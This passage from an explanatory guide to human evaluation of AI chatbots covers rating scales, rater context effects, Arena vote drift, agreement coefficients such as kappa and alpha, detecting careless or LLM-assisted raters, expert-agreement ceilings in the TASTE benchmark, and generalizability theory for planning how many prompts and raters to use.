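| 3. Moderately | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| 4. Mostly | 85 | 40 | 60 |
| 5. Fully | 100 | 40 | 0 |

Averaging the category numbers gives B 3.8 and C 3.6. Averaging the categories' actual positions gives B 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 74 and C 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 85 = 79. C is the more respectful chatbot, but averaging the category numbers ranks B above it.

A designer can check for this danger without knowing the categories' positions, by counting how many ratings each chatbot received at or above each category. B has more 5s than C and more ratings of at least 4, but only 80 ratings of at least 2, compared with C's 100. Because B leads at some levels and C at another, the winner depends on the distances between categories. If B had led or tied at every level, no set of distances could have put C ahead.

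*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) cites research showing that some stretching of the scale could reverse virtually any finding based on such ratings. Many of these reversals may require distances between scale points that no rater would plausibly have in mind, so it is more useful to know how easily reversals occur in practice. The paper notes that researchers have had no measure of this.

Even if the distances between scale points were equal, rounding could still reverse the order of two systems, as *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) shows. Suppose raters round every impression up to the next whole number. If all of C's replies are worth 3.0, C averages 3.0. If half of B's replies are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, B's true average is 2.6. But raters record 3s and 4s, so B averages 3.5 and ranks above C. This can happen only when the true gap is less than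 one point, as it often is between competing AI systems.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also compared different sizes of the language model GPT-3 and human writers. They expected people to prefer stories from larger models over those from smaller ones, and human stories over those from the smallest model. Average ratings on a five-point scale matched two of the five expected preferences. When people instead read some stories from each of two sources and estimated how likely they were to prefer one source over the other, their answers matched all five. The test assumes, plausibly for GPT-3, that larger models did write better stories.

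Researchers have argued for decades about whether averages are acceptable anyway. Syiem and Velloso report broad agreement that answers to a single question are ordinal, while some statisticians defend averaging over many related questions. Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal regression, which assumes that each rater has an impression somewhere on a continuous scale and chooses a category according to the cut points on either side of it. A rater whose impression lies between the third and fourth cut points chooses a 4. The method estimates the cut points from the data, so they can be unevenly spaced. In the example above, it would also have to allow for B's replies varying much more than C's.

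### Wording, categories and question order

*A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017) draws on 88 publications about scale design. One of the clearer findings is that asking directly about a property gives better data than asking people whether they agree with a statement, because some respondents tend to agree whatever the statement. "How respectful is this reply?", with answers from "not at all respectful" to "completely respectful", is therefore a safer question than "Do you agree that this reply is respectful?" Several questions in the Measuring Hate Speech instrument asked people whether they agreed with a statement, so the same tendency may have affected its ratings.

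Most studies favour more than two categories, but researchers variously recommend five to seven, seven to ten, or eleven. DeCastellarnau found no evidence that agreement scales improve beyond five points, but found that scales that name the property directly improve with seven or more. Extra categories help only if raters can tell them apart. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* found that respondents could not reliably distinguish all seven categories. This kind of test also shows whether categories work in their intended order. For a respect benchmark with untrained raters, five categories are a reasonable number to trial first.

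Most studies also find that a scale is more reliable when every category has a verbal label. The labels at the ends should leave little room for interpretation. "Not at all" and "completely" mark fixed limits, but raters may disagree about where "fairly respectful" ends and "very respectful" begins.

A midpoint makes sense on a scale with two opposite ends, such as disrespectful to respectful, where it means neither. On a scale from no respect to full respect, the midpoint means a moderate amount, but raters may also use it for "I can't tell" or "about normal for a chatbot". Omitting the midpoint forces raters with a neutral view to take a side, while including it makes it easy for tired raters to answer without thinking. A separate "cannot judge" option would distinguish a missing opinion from a moderate one. Studies disagree about whether this option improves the data, and many researchers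 believe it encourages raters to skip difficult questions.

The order of questions matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that raters labelled 46.6% of a set of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. If a benchmark's organisers swap two questions from one year to the next, an unchanged system's score could move by several points. Randomising the order prevents one question from always coming first, but each rater's answers still depend on the order they saw.

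When raters answer several questions about the same reply, their overall impression can also influence every answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, a rater who enjoys a chatbot's friendly opening may score it too generously on whether it took account of the user's missed loan payments. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) asked people to rate voice assistants on four specific qualities and on overall satisfaction. Ratings of response quality and task effectiveness correlated at 0.79, and each of the four qualities correlated with overall satisfaction at between 0.63 and 0.78. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would assistants that were good at everything in some conversations and bad at everything in others.

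Asking each question in a separate task would help tell the two apart. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that this lowers the correlations between criteria but costs more. With four questions and five raters per question, 20 people would have to read each reply instead of five.

### The standard in a rater's memory

A rater who gives a reply a 3 has to compare it with something, usually other replies they have seen. The psychologist Harry Helson called this reference the adaptation level, a kind of running average of a person's experience. As people encounter better things, the reference rises and the same object seems worse.

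Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory of 1965 describes the effect in more detail. It holds that a rating depends on where an item lies between the worst and best items the rater has seen, and on the share of those items it beats. Suppose a rater sees a reply of quality 60 among replies of quality 20, 30, 40 and 80. It lies two thirds of the way from worst to best and beats three of the other four. If the two factors count equally, its position is (0.67 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.71, or about 3.8 on a five-point scale. Among replies of quality 50, 70, 80 and 90, the same reply lies a quarter of the way from worst to best and beats one of the other four, so its position falls to 0.25, or a rating of 2.

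Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, observed this with computer-generated voices. In an earlier test, listeners had rated 187 systems from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and nobody had given a 1 to any sample from the top 11, five of which were recordings of real people. New listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s, and the score of the lowest-ranked system fell by 1.28 points. These listeners still used the high grades more than the low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

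The narrower test also separated the top systems better, with statistically significant differences between 25 pairs, compared with two in the original. Designers who only want to separate the best systems may do well to leave out the weak ones, provided that nobody compares the scores with those from another test. Such comparisons can mislead because a system's score depends on the other systems in the test. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) found that speech systems from 2013 lost a full point when listeners heard them alongside modern ones.

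Comparisons depend less on memory because the rater sees both replies at once. If a rater becomes stricter and privately grades both replies one point lower, the difference between the grades stays the same, and so does the vote. But comparisons have their own context effects. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that preferences can depend on which other replies are available and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

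### Rising standards on Arena

People also encounter better AI systems outside the benchmark, which can raise their standards between rounds of rating. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this effect in old Arena votes to see whether complaints that a chatbot has got worse could arise even when its developer has changed nothing. They kept only the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both anonymous systems had fixed versions. Some of these systems were dated releases that the vendor promises not to change, and others were models with publicly downloadable weights. Voters could prefer either reply, declare a tie or choose "both are bad".

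The last option, rejecting both replies, adds an absolute judgement to the comparison. In the researchers' model of a vote, each reply has a perceived quality and the voter has a threshold for what is acceptable. If the replies are worth 6 and 5 and the threshold is 4, the voter picks the first. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both, even though the first is still better.

The votes fitted this model. For the same pair of unchanged systems, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and their combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

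The relative judgements were steadier. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger system's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). The stronger system's share had fallen during the first months of the data, when there were few votes and few systems, so the evidence that comparisons stay stable comes mainly from 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes.

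The rise also appeared within individual voters, so a change in who visited the site, such as enthusiasts coming first and sceptics later, cannot fully explain it. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When Chen and colleagues compared votes by the same voter on the same pair at least a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. Newcomers also had higher standards, and were 1.25 points more likely to reject both replies for each month later that they first voted. Voters were not harsher in the round after they saw a strong system, which suggests that standards change with long experience rather than from one vote to the next.

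Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise. After the researchers adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, it was still 1.63 points a month, and for easy English prompts it was 1.30. The rise also appeared in periods when Arena's website did not change, and among systems whose replies had kept a stable length, which makes hidden changes to the systems a less likely explanation.

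The data end in August 2024, so they cannot show whether standards have kept rising at that pace. Arena identified voters by network address, so several people in an office may count as one voter, and one person may count as several. The log contains no prompts or replies, so nobody can check how people judged identical text at different times. We also cannot tell from the log whether a voter demands more or reads more carefully and notices more mistakes. Better AI is a plausible cause of the rising standards, but the average quality of Arena's systems rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well.

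Rising standards can hide chatbots' progress from anyone who tracks only the share of "both are bad" votes. An average system from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, yet that share across the whole site was 19.4% at the beginning of that period and 20.6% at the end.

### Frozen reference models

The remedy is to keep some unchanged systems in the benchmark and have people judge them in the same period as the new ones. Suppose raters reject 15% of a chatbot's replies in January and 21% in June, while their rejection rate for the unchanged systems rises by 5 points. Only the remaining 1 point can reflect something particular to the chatbot, such as an update.

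Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen systems with many votes. For each system, they measured the monthly drift on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the votes on its own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 systems showed a significant rise in "both are bad", and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19. Three systems still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works better for a group of systems than for any single one.

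The correction assumes that raters' standards have risen equally for the reference systems and the others. If the crowd grows tired of courtesy phrases in particular, a blunt reference system will understate the drift for a chatbot that uses many of them. References should therefore vary in style as well as quality. A reference system can also become too weak to be useful, because once raters reject all its replies, its score cannot fall any further when standards rise.

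A frozen system still has to answer new prompts, which may be harder than the old ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved replies to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference. For the respect benchmark, the organisers could save 50 replies of varying quality and mix them unmarked into every round of ratings. They should also publish the uncorrected scores, because if people now expect more respect from a chatbot, an unchanged chatbot does satisfy them less.

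### When neither reply is good enough

Comparisons avoid much of this drift, but they show only which reply is better, and some decisions require knowing whether either reply is good enough. If two chatbots both tell a user in debt to ignore letters from a court, one of them will still win the vote. Similarly, a system can have a 60% win rate against last year's system whether both are safe or neither is.

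Even a very high win rate can hide serious failures. Suppose chatbot B wins 95 of 100 comparisons because its advice is clearer, but gives dangerous advice in the other five. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue more generally that people may prefer the system that loses most comparisons if its rival sometimes fails catastrophically. To check a safety threshold, such as no more than one harmful reply in 1,000, raters need to judge each reply against a written standard and count the failures.

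Arena's "both are bad" button provides only part of this information. When a voter picks a winner, the vote doesn't show whether the losing reply was acceptable, and the winner may only have been the less bad of the two.

Several benchmarks therefore collect both kinds of judgement. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which tests chatbots for healthcare, asks raters to mark each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on qualities such as accuracy, and separately to compare answers in pairs. *PresenceBench* takes correctness into account before preference and assesses safety separately. Zhao and colleagues combined ratings and comparisons into a single score for each painting. They ranked the paintings by comparisons, then anchored the ranking to the 1-to-5 scale using the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Scores from two statistical methods differed by an average of 0.16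 points with these anchors and 0.28 without them.

For the respect benchmark, raters could choose the more respectful of two replies and then say whether each one was acceptable. The choices would rank the chatbots, and the acceptability answers would show how often each chatbot gave unacceptable replies. Because seeing one reply can affect how raters judge another, any figure used to decide whether a chatbot is safe to release should come from raters who saw its replies one at a time, with no other reply beside them.

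## Checking whether raters agree and what agreement proves

One rater may give a chatbot's reply to the user in debt a 2 while another gives it a 5. If that happens often, a chatbot's score depends heavily on who read its replies, so designers check how far raters agree before relying on an average. The percentage of identical answers is a poor measure of agreement because raters who click at random also agree some of the time, and more often when one answer is much more common than the others. Agreement coefficients correct for this chance agreement.

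### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept using each category equally often but assigned ratings to items at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. For ordered categories, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so a 4 and a 5 count as closer than a 1 and a 5.

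Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, handles any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

The designer chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. For unordered categories, any two different answers are equally far apart. For numbers, the usual distance is the squared difference. Suppose three raters score four replies for respect, but only two of them score each reply.

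| Reply | Rater X | Rater Y | Rater Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 3 | – | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | – |

The squared differences between the two ratings of each reply are 1, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.75. To get the expected disagreement, the designer compares all eight ratings with one another, regardless of which reply they belong to. The 28 possible pairs have an average squared difference of 5.11, so alpha is 1 − 0.75 ÷ 5.11 = 0.85.

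The intraclass correlation, which suits numeric ratings, is the share of variance in ratings that comes from differences between items. Suppose the variance is 0.60 between replies, 0.20 between strict and lenient raters, and 0.40 from everything else. For a single rating, the intraclass correlation is 0.60 ÷ 1.20 = 0.50. If every rater scores every reply, a strict rater lowers every reply's score equally, which doesn't change their order. A designer who only wants a ranking can then leave out the 0.20, which gives 0.60 ÷ 1.00 = 0.60.

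Averaging five raters divides the last two variances by five, so the intraclass correlation of the average is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.12) = 0.83. Designers use this version to plan how many raters they need. Because the same ratings can yield 0.50, 0.60 or 0.83, a published figure means little to readers who don't know which version it is.

The choice of coefficient depends on the kind of rating and on whether any are missing.

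| Ratings | Two raters, none missing | More raters, none missing | Some missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories | Cohen's kappa | Alpha | Alpha |
| Ordered categories | Weighted kappa | Alpha with ordinal distances | Alpha with ordinal distances |
| Numbers with equal steps | Intraclass correlation | Intraclass correlation | Alpha with squared differences |

In most crowd-rated benchmarks, each rater sees only a small share of the items, so alpha is usually the practical choice. When raters choose between two replies and the organisers shuffle the order of the replies, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is roughly twice the observed agreement minus 1. For example, 77% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.54.

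### When bad replies become rare

Suppose two raters judge 100 replies as safe or unsafe and agree on 92 of them. Their kappa depends on how the replies divide between the two categories.

| Replies | Both "safe" | Both "unsafe" | Disagreements | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe | 90 | 2 | 4 and 4 | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Evenly mixed | 46 | 46 | 4 and 4 | 0.500 | 0.84 |

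Each rater labels 94 of the mostly safe replies "safe" and 6 "unsafe". They would agree by chance on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887 of the replies, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. For the evenly mixed replies, chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. Alpha has the same weakness and is also 0.29 for the mostly safe replies.

Medical researchers have known since at least 1990, when Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the problem, that kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. The problem matters more for AI because developers work to make bad replies rare. Suppose each rater judges 95% of safe replies and 95% of unsafe replies correctly, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Two raters will then agree on 90.5% of replies, whatever share of them is unsafe, but kappa will fall as unsafe replies become rarer.

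| Share of replies that are unsafe | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 90.5% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 |

When kappa falls from one year to the next because unsafe replies have become rarer, organisers might replace good raters or rewrite clear instructions. But they shouldn't dismiss the low value, because raters who were accurate enough when half the replies were unsafe are no longer accurate enough to tell the few that remain from the safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 replies are unsafe, a rater with 95% accuracy flags 95 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 84% of the flags are mistakes.

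Organisers can show the problem by reporting agreement separately for each answer. In the mostly safe set, the raters made 12 "unsafe" judgements in total, 4 of them on replies that both had flagged, so agreement on "unsafe" is 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33. Agreement on "safe" is 180 ÷ 188 = 0.96. Organisers can also check agreement on a sample with extra replies that they suspect are unsafe, and keep the mix of safe and unsafe replies constant from year to year so that the kappas are comparable.

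Some statisticians prefer Kilem Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare categories. For the same replies that gave a kappa of 0.29, AC1 is 0.91. An organiser could publish whichever number looked better, so readers need the counts as well.

### Close competitors and fixed cut-offs

Rare categories lower kappa because they leave little variation for raters to agree about. The reliability of numeric scores falls for the same reason when the systems are closely matched, as the four chatbots earlier were. If the error variance is 0.10, a varied group of chatbots with a true variance of 0.40 has a reliability of 0.80, while a group of leading chatbots with a true variance of 0.05 has a reliability of only 0.33.

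Researchers often judge reliability against a fixed cut-off. Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook *Psychometric Theory* suggested 0.70 for early research, 0.80 for basic research, and at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. In 1977, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch labelled kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". Their labels are still popular, though they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

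In the example, the wide field passes the 0.80 cut-off and the leading group fails it, although the raters and the amount of error are the same. An organiser could make the leading group pass by adding some terrible chatbots to it, but this would not help readers choose between the leaders.

Reporting the error in points on the scale is more useful. The typical error in one chatbot's score is √0.10, or 0.32 points. The difference between two chatbots' scores contains both errors, so its typical error is √0.20, or 0.45 points. Two chatbots need to be about 1.96 × 0.45 = 0.88 points apart before a 95% interval for their difference excludes zero. That figure stays the same when the organiser adds weak chatbots, and readers can compare it with the gap they care about.

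A fixed cut-off for agreement can still be a useful warning when the same mix of items and systems returns each year. But it can't show that raters agree for the right reason. The crowds that rewarded courtesy phrases would have passed almost any cut-off. Raters can also agree closely on a scale whose categories do not work.

### Careless raters and honest dissenters

As few as 20 repeated items can help tell a careless rater from an honest dissenter. Suppose two raters each agree with the majority on only 60% of yes-or-no questions about whether a reply is respectful. Three weeks later, the organiser shows both of them 20 of the same replies. The first rater repeats 18 of her answers, and the second repeats 11 of his. Someone tossing a coin would repeat about 10, and would repeat 18 or more only about once in 5,000 attempts. The first rater therefore has a stable view that differs from the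 majority's, while the second rater's answers look like guesses.

The gap between the two rounds matters because people who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are. Repetition also can't catch someone who answers "yes" to everything, since that person repeats all 20 answers. Organisers therefore add attention checks, which are questions that any careful reader would answer correctly. A suitable check is "Does the reply mention the missed loan payments?" Using "Is this reply respectful?" as a check would remove people for their opinions, even if the organiser thinks the answer is obvious.

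Careful raters sometimes fail checks too, so it works better to set several easy checks and allow some mistakes than to require a perfect result on a few. Suppose a careful rater passes each yes-or-no check 95% of the time and a guesser passes half the time. If the organiser sets three checks and allows no mistakes, 14% of careful raters fail and 12.5% of guessers pass. With eight checks and one mistake allowed, only about 6% of careful raters fail and 3.5% of guessers pass.

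The same idea applies to a whole crowd. Spearman's 1904 correction divides the correlation between two raters by the square root of the product of their correlations with themselves:

corrected correlation = r₁₂ ÷ √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.42. If each rater's scores from two occasions correlate at only 0.45, the correlation corrected for inconsistency is 0.42 ÷ 0.45 = 0.93. Inconsistency then explains almost all their disagreement, and clearer instructions or more careful raters would help. If each rater's scores from two occasions correlate at 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.60. Much of the disagreement then comes from different standards or opinions, and the organiser should look at who disagrees and about what.

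### Raters who use language models

A rater who asks a chatbot for the answers can pass all these tests. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that posed as a person filling in surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Such an agent can also answer consistently, which makes it look like an ideal rater.

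Many crowd workers use language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of this small sample had used a language model. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of people on another platform said they had used one to answer open-ended survey questions.

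These figures come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves much more effort than it would in clicking a number from 1 to 5. Workers may therefore have less reason to use one for ratings, although having to read long replies could change that. Cheating is also harder to detect in ratings, because a number has no writing style. Chatbots have become much more common since the Mechanical Turk study, so its estimate may be too low for writing tasks today.

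Raters who copy answers from the same model tend to agree with one another, which can make the crowd look more reliable. Suppose two honest raters agree on 70% of yes-or-no judgements, as do an honest rater and a copier, while two copiers agree on 95%. If 60% of the crowd copies, both members of a random pair are copiers 36% of the time, and average agreement rises to 0.36 × 95% + 0.64 × 70% = 79%. With evenly split answers, kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.58, even though the organiser has fewer independent opinions.

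When raters copy their ratings from a model, its biases also become part of the measurement. If the model favours courtesy phrases, each of these raters adds the same bias, so hiring more of them won't average it away. The model may also end up grading replies from a chatbot built on it.

A sudden rise in agreement is therefore a reason to investigate. Organisers can compare raters' answers with those of popular chatbots, but a match alone proves little because honest people often agree with a chatbot. Prevention helps somewhat. In a later experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues roughly halved workers' use of language models by asking them not to use them and making copying harder. They also found that summaries written with a model's help were good but more alike than those written without it.

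### Human agreement as a ceiling

When a benchmark scores an AI model on how well it matches human judgements, readers need to know how well people agree with one another. If two people agree on only 77% of items, nobody should expect the model to reach 100%. Researchers often treat this agreement rate as a ceiling for the model's score.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this approach to test whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair the model has to choose the one that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

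Baig and colleagues had another Anthropic model write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They spent about six minutes per proposal working alone, then about four more discussing disagreements with a partner and revising their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers comparing proposals for the same question agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, researchers who had not talked to each other agreed 49% of the time, so discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement rose only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%.

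Recordings of the discussions suggest that carelessness explains only some of the disagreements. Misreading a proposal accounted for 17% of them and confusing text for another 6%. In 23%, researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. These filters raised agreement partly by leaving out close calls, just as a wider range of chatbots raises reliability. The 77% therefore measures how often experts agree on relatively clear cases, and they would agree less often on a typical pair.

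The human estimate is also uncertain. Because few researchers had scored both proposals in a pair, Baig and colleagues usually compared scores from different people. They found 77.4% agreement on 85 pairs, after excluding seven ties. Other ways of limiting how often the same proposal appeared gave 70% to 82%. A more common measure, which includes only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% in *TASTE* but covers 50 pairs.

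Fable 5's result is even less certain. The standard error of 60% on 92 pairs is √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 92), or 5.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. That puts the model below the human estimate but barely above guessing. The true uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs use only 50 different proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That leaves only about 4 correct answers on the 18 pairs that shared a question, where models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly. The researchers had told raters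 not to judge the proposals that way.

The comparison also favoured the researchers, because they could revise their scores after a discussion and the models could not. In comments on *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Only ten people took part, all from two organisations. One of the ten supplied the correct answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the benchmark partly tests whether a model shares that person's taste.

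Newer models have not closed the gap. Baig and colleagues also tested seven models released the month after Fable 5, and they scored between 48% and 59%. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). A model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so only a result below that range would be good evidence that a model tends to prefer the proposals researchers reject.

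A model's score against an answer key can't show whether the model or the key is right, because the model loses marks wherever it is right and the key is wrong. When the answer key consists of opinions, agreement with it measures how well a model predicts those opinions.

A model can also match human raters more often than they match each other. Suppose that for every pair of proposals, 87% of researchers prefer the same one. Two randomly chosen researchers will agree 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of the time, but a model that always chooses the more popular proposal will match a randomly chosen researcher 87% of the time. The model can beat the typical expert at this task without being a better judge of research, because it never takes the minority view.

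The TASTE estimate comes from experts and doesn't carry over to a crowd. Prolific, which supplied HUMAINE's participants, tried to predict which of two replies its raters would choose and got 34% wrong. Giving a language model both replies, and even the rater's earlier reasoning, changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. Looking for hidden groups of raters with similar tastes didn't help either. The remaining choices may still be predictable, and Prolific has a commercial interest in human judgement being hard to replace. Asking the same raters to judge the same pairs again would show how much of the 34% is inconsistency that no model could predict.

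Designers can avoid the ceiling when they can measure results directly. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight research problems and compared the results of the experiments they designed with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem. A model could therefore surpass the experts without agreeing with them. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' best attempts and used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the TASTE result, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from judging which proposal is worth pursuing.

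## Deciding how many items, raters and replies to collect

Suppose the organisers of the respect benchmark can afford 300 ratings for each chatbot. They could have one person rate replies to 300 prompts, ten people each rate replies to the same 30 prompts, or something in between. They need more raters if raters disagree about which chatbot is more respectful, and more prompts if the chatbots' ranking changes from one prompt to the next.

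Researchers can decide how many items, raters and replies to collect using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963. They run a pilot, split the variation in its ratings by source, and use the results to predict the reliability of designs they haven't tried. An agreement coefficient isn't enough for this decision because it covers only the disagreement between raters. The theory's name refers to the question of how far a score generalises from the prompts and raters in a test to all those the organisers might have used.

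### Splitting the variation by source

In an example with invented figures, four chatbots each answer 20 prompts and the same five people rate all 80 replies, giving 400 ratings. Hard prompts and strict raters lower all four chatbots' ratings alike, so they don't affect their ranking. Four other sources of variation do affect the ranking, and each has its own variance component.

| Source | Meaning | Variance |
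|---|---|---|
| System | Real differences between the chatbots' averages | 0.04 |
| System-by-item | A chatbot does better or worse on some prompts than its average suggests | 0.40 |
| System-by-rater | A rater favours one chatbot more than other raters do | 0.02 |
| Residual | Everything else, such as a moment's inattention | 0.60 |

The organisers can calculate these components from mean squares, which standard statistical software reports. A mean square measures how much the ratings vary for one source, but it also picks up variation from others. With 20 prompts and five raters, the mean squares would look like this:

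| Mean square | What it contains | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | residual | 0.60 |
| System-by-rater | residual + 20 × system-by-rater | 1.00 |
| System-by-item | residual + 5 × system-by-item | 2.60 |
| System | residual + 20 × system-by-rater + 5 × system-by-item + 100 × system | 7.00 |

The system-by-rater component is (1.00 − 0.60) ÷ 20 = 0.02, and the system-by-item component is (2.60 − 0.60) ÷ 5 = 0.40. The system component is the last value in the table minus 0.60 and the two differences above, divided by 100, or (7.00 − 0.60 − 0.40 − 2.00) ÷ 100 = 0.04.

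The pilot needs several ratings of each reply. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains that with only one judgement per system and item, system-by-item variation can't be separated from random noise. A chatbot that handles the debt prompt badly would then look the same as one that happened to get a low rating.

Four chatbots are too few to estimate the system component well. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied the theory to benchmarks rated by language models and found that, even with 42 systems, the uncertainty in this component was more than 100% of the estimate. The smallest difference a benchmark could detect does not depend on the system component, and it was known to within about 7%. Organisers should therefore plan around that difference and treat a predicted reliability as a rough guide.

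*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that a pilot vary everything that will vary in real use. If every pilot prompt is about debt, the pilot's estimate of the system-by-item component will probably be too small for a benchmark that also covers email and medical questions.

### Three hundred ratings per chatbot

If the same raters judge every reply, the pilot's components predict the error of any design:

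relative error = 0.40 ÷ items + 0.02 ÷ raters + 0.60 ÷ (items × raters)

reliability = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + relative error)

The error is "relative" because it concerns only the differences between chatbots. The table applies the formula to four ways of allocating 300 ratings per chatbot. The last column gives the smallest detectable difference between two chatbots, again at the 95% level, calculated as 1.96 × √(2 × relative error).

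| Prompts × raters | Error from prompts | Error from raters | Residual error | Reliability | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0200 | 0.0020 | 0.63 | 0.42 points |
| 100 × 3 | 0.0040 | 0.0067 | 0.0020 | 0.76 | 0.31 points |
| 60 × 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.76 | 0.31 points |
| 30 × 10 | 0.0133 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.70 | 0.36 points |

The residual is the largest component, but it doesn't affect the choice because every design divides it by 300. In the first row, the smallest component adds the most error, because a single rater's preference for one chatbot recurs across all 300 prompts and never averages out.

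Error is lowest when prompts and raters contribute equally to it. Since 0.40 is 20 times 0.02, that happens with 20 prompts per rater, or about 77 prompts and four raters for this budget. Using 75 prompts and four raters also gives a reliability of 0.76, so the organisers don't need to hit the optimum exactly. With a larger budget, they should add both prompts and raters.

Adding only prompts eventually stops improving reliability. With one rater, reliability approaches a ceiling of 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.02) = 0.67 as the number of prompts grows. Anand calculated this ceiling for four sets of prompts, using nine language models as raters, and got values between 0.60 and 0.79. Leaving out a weak model, an old one and a duplicate raised the ceilings to between 0.80 and 0.93. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the organisers say what kind of rater it applies to.

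Human raters may have lower ceilings. Anand also analysed human ratings of article summaries, in which the system-by-rater variance was 0.34 times the system variance for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. These ratios imply ceilings of about 0.75 for a single expert and 0.60 for a single crowd worker. The worked example assumes a ratio of 0.5. Anand's ratios come from three experts and five crowd workers who rated one quality in an old dataset, so another task could give quite different values.

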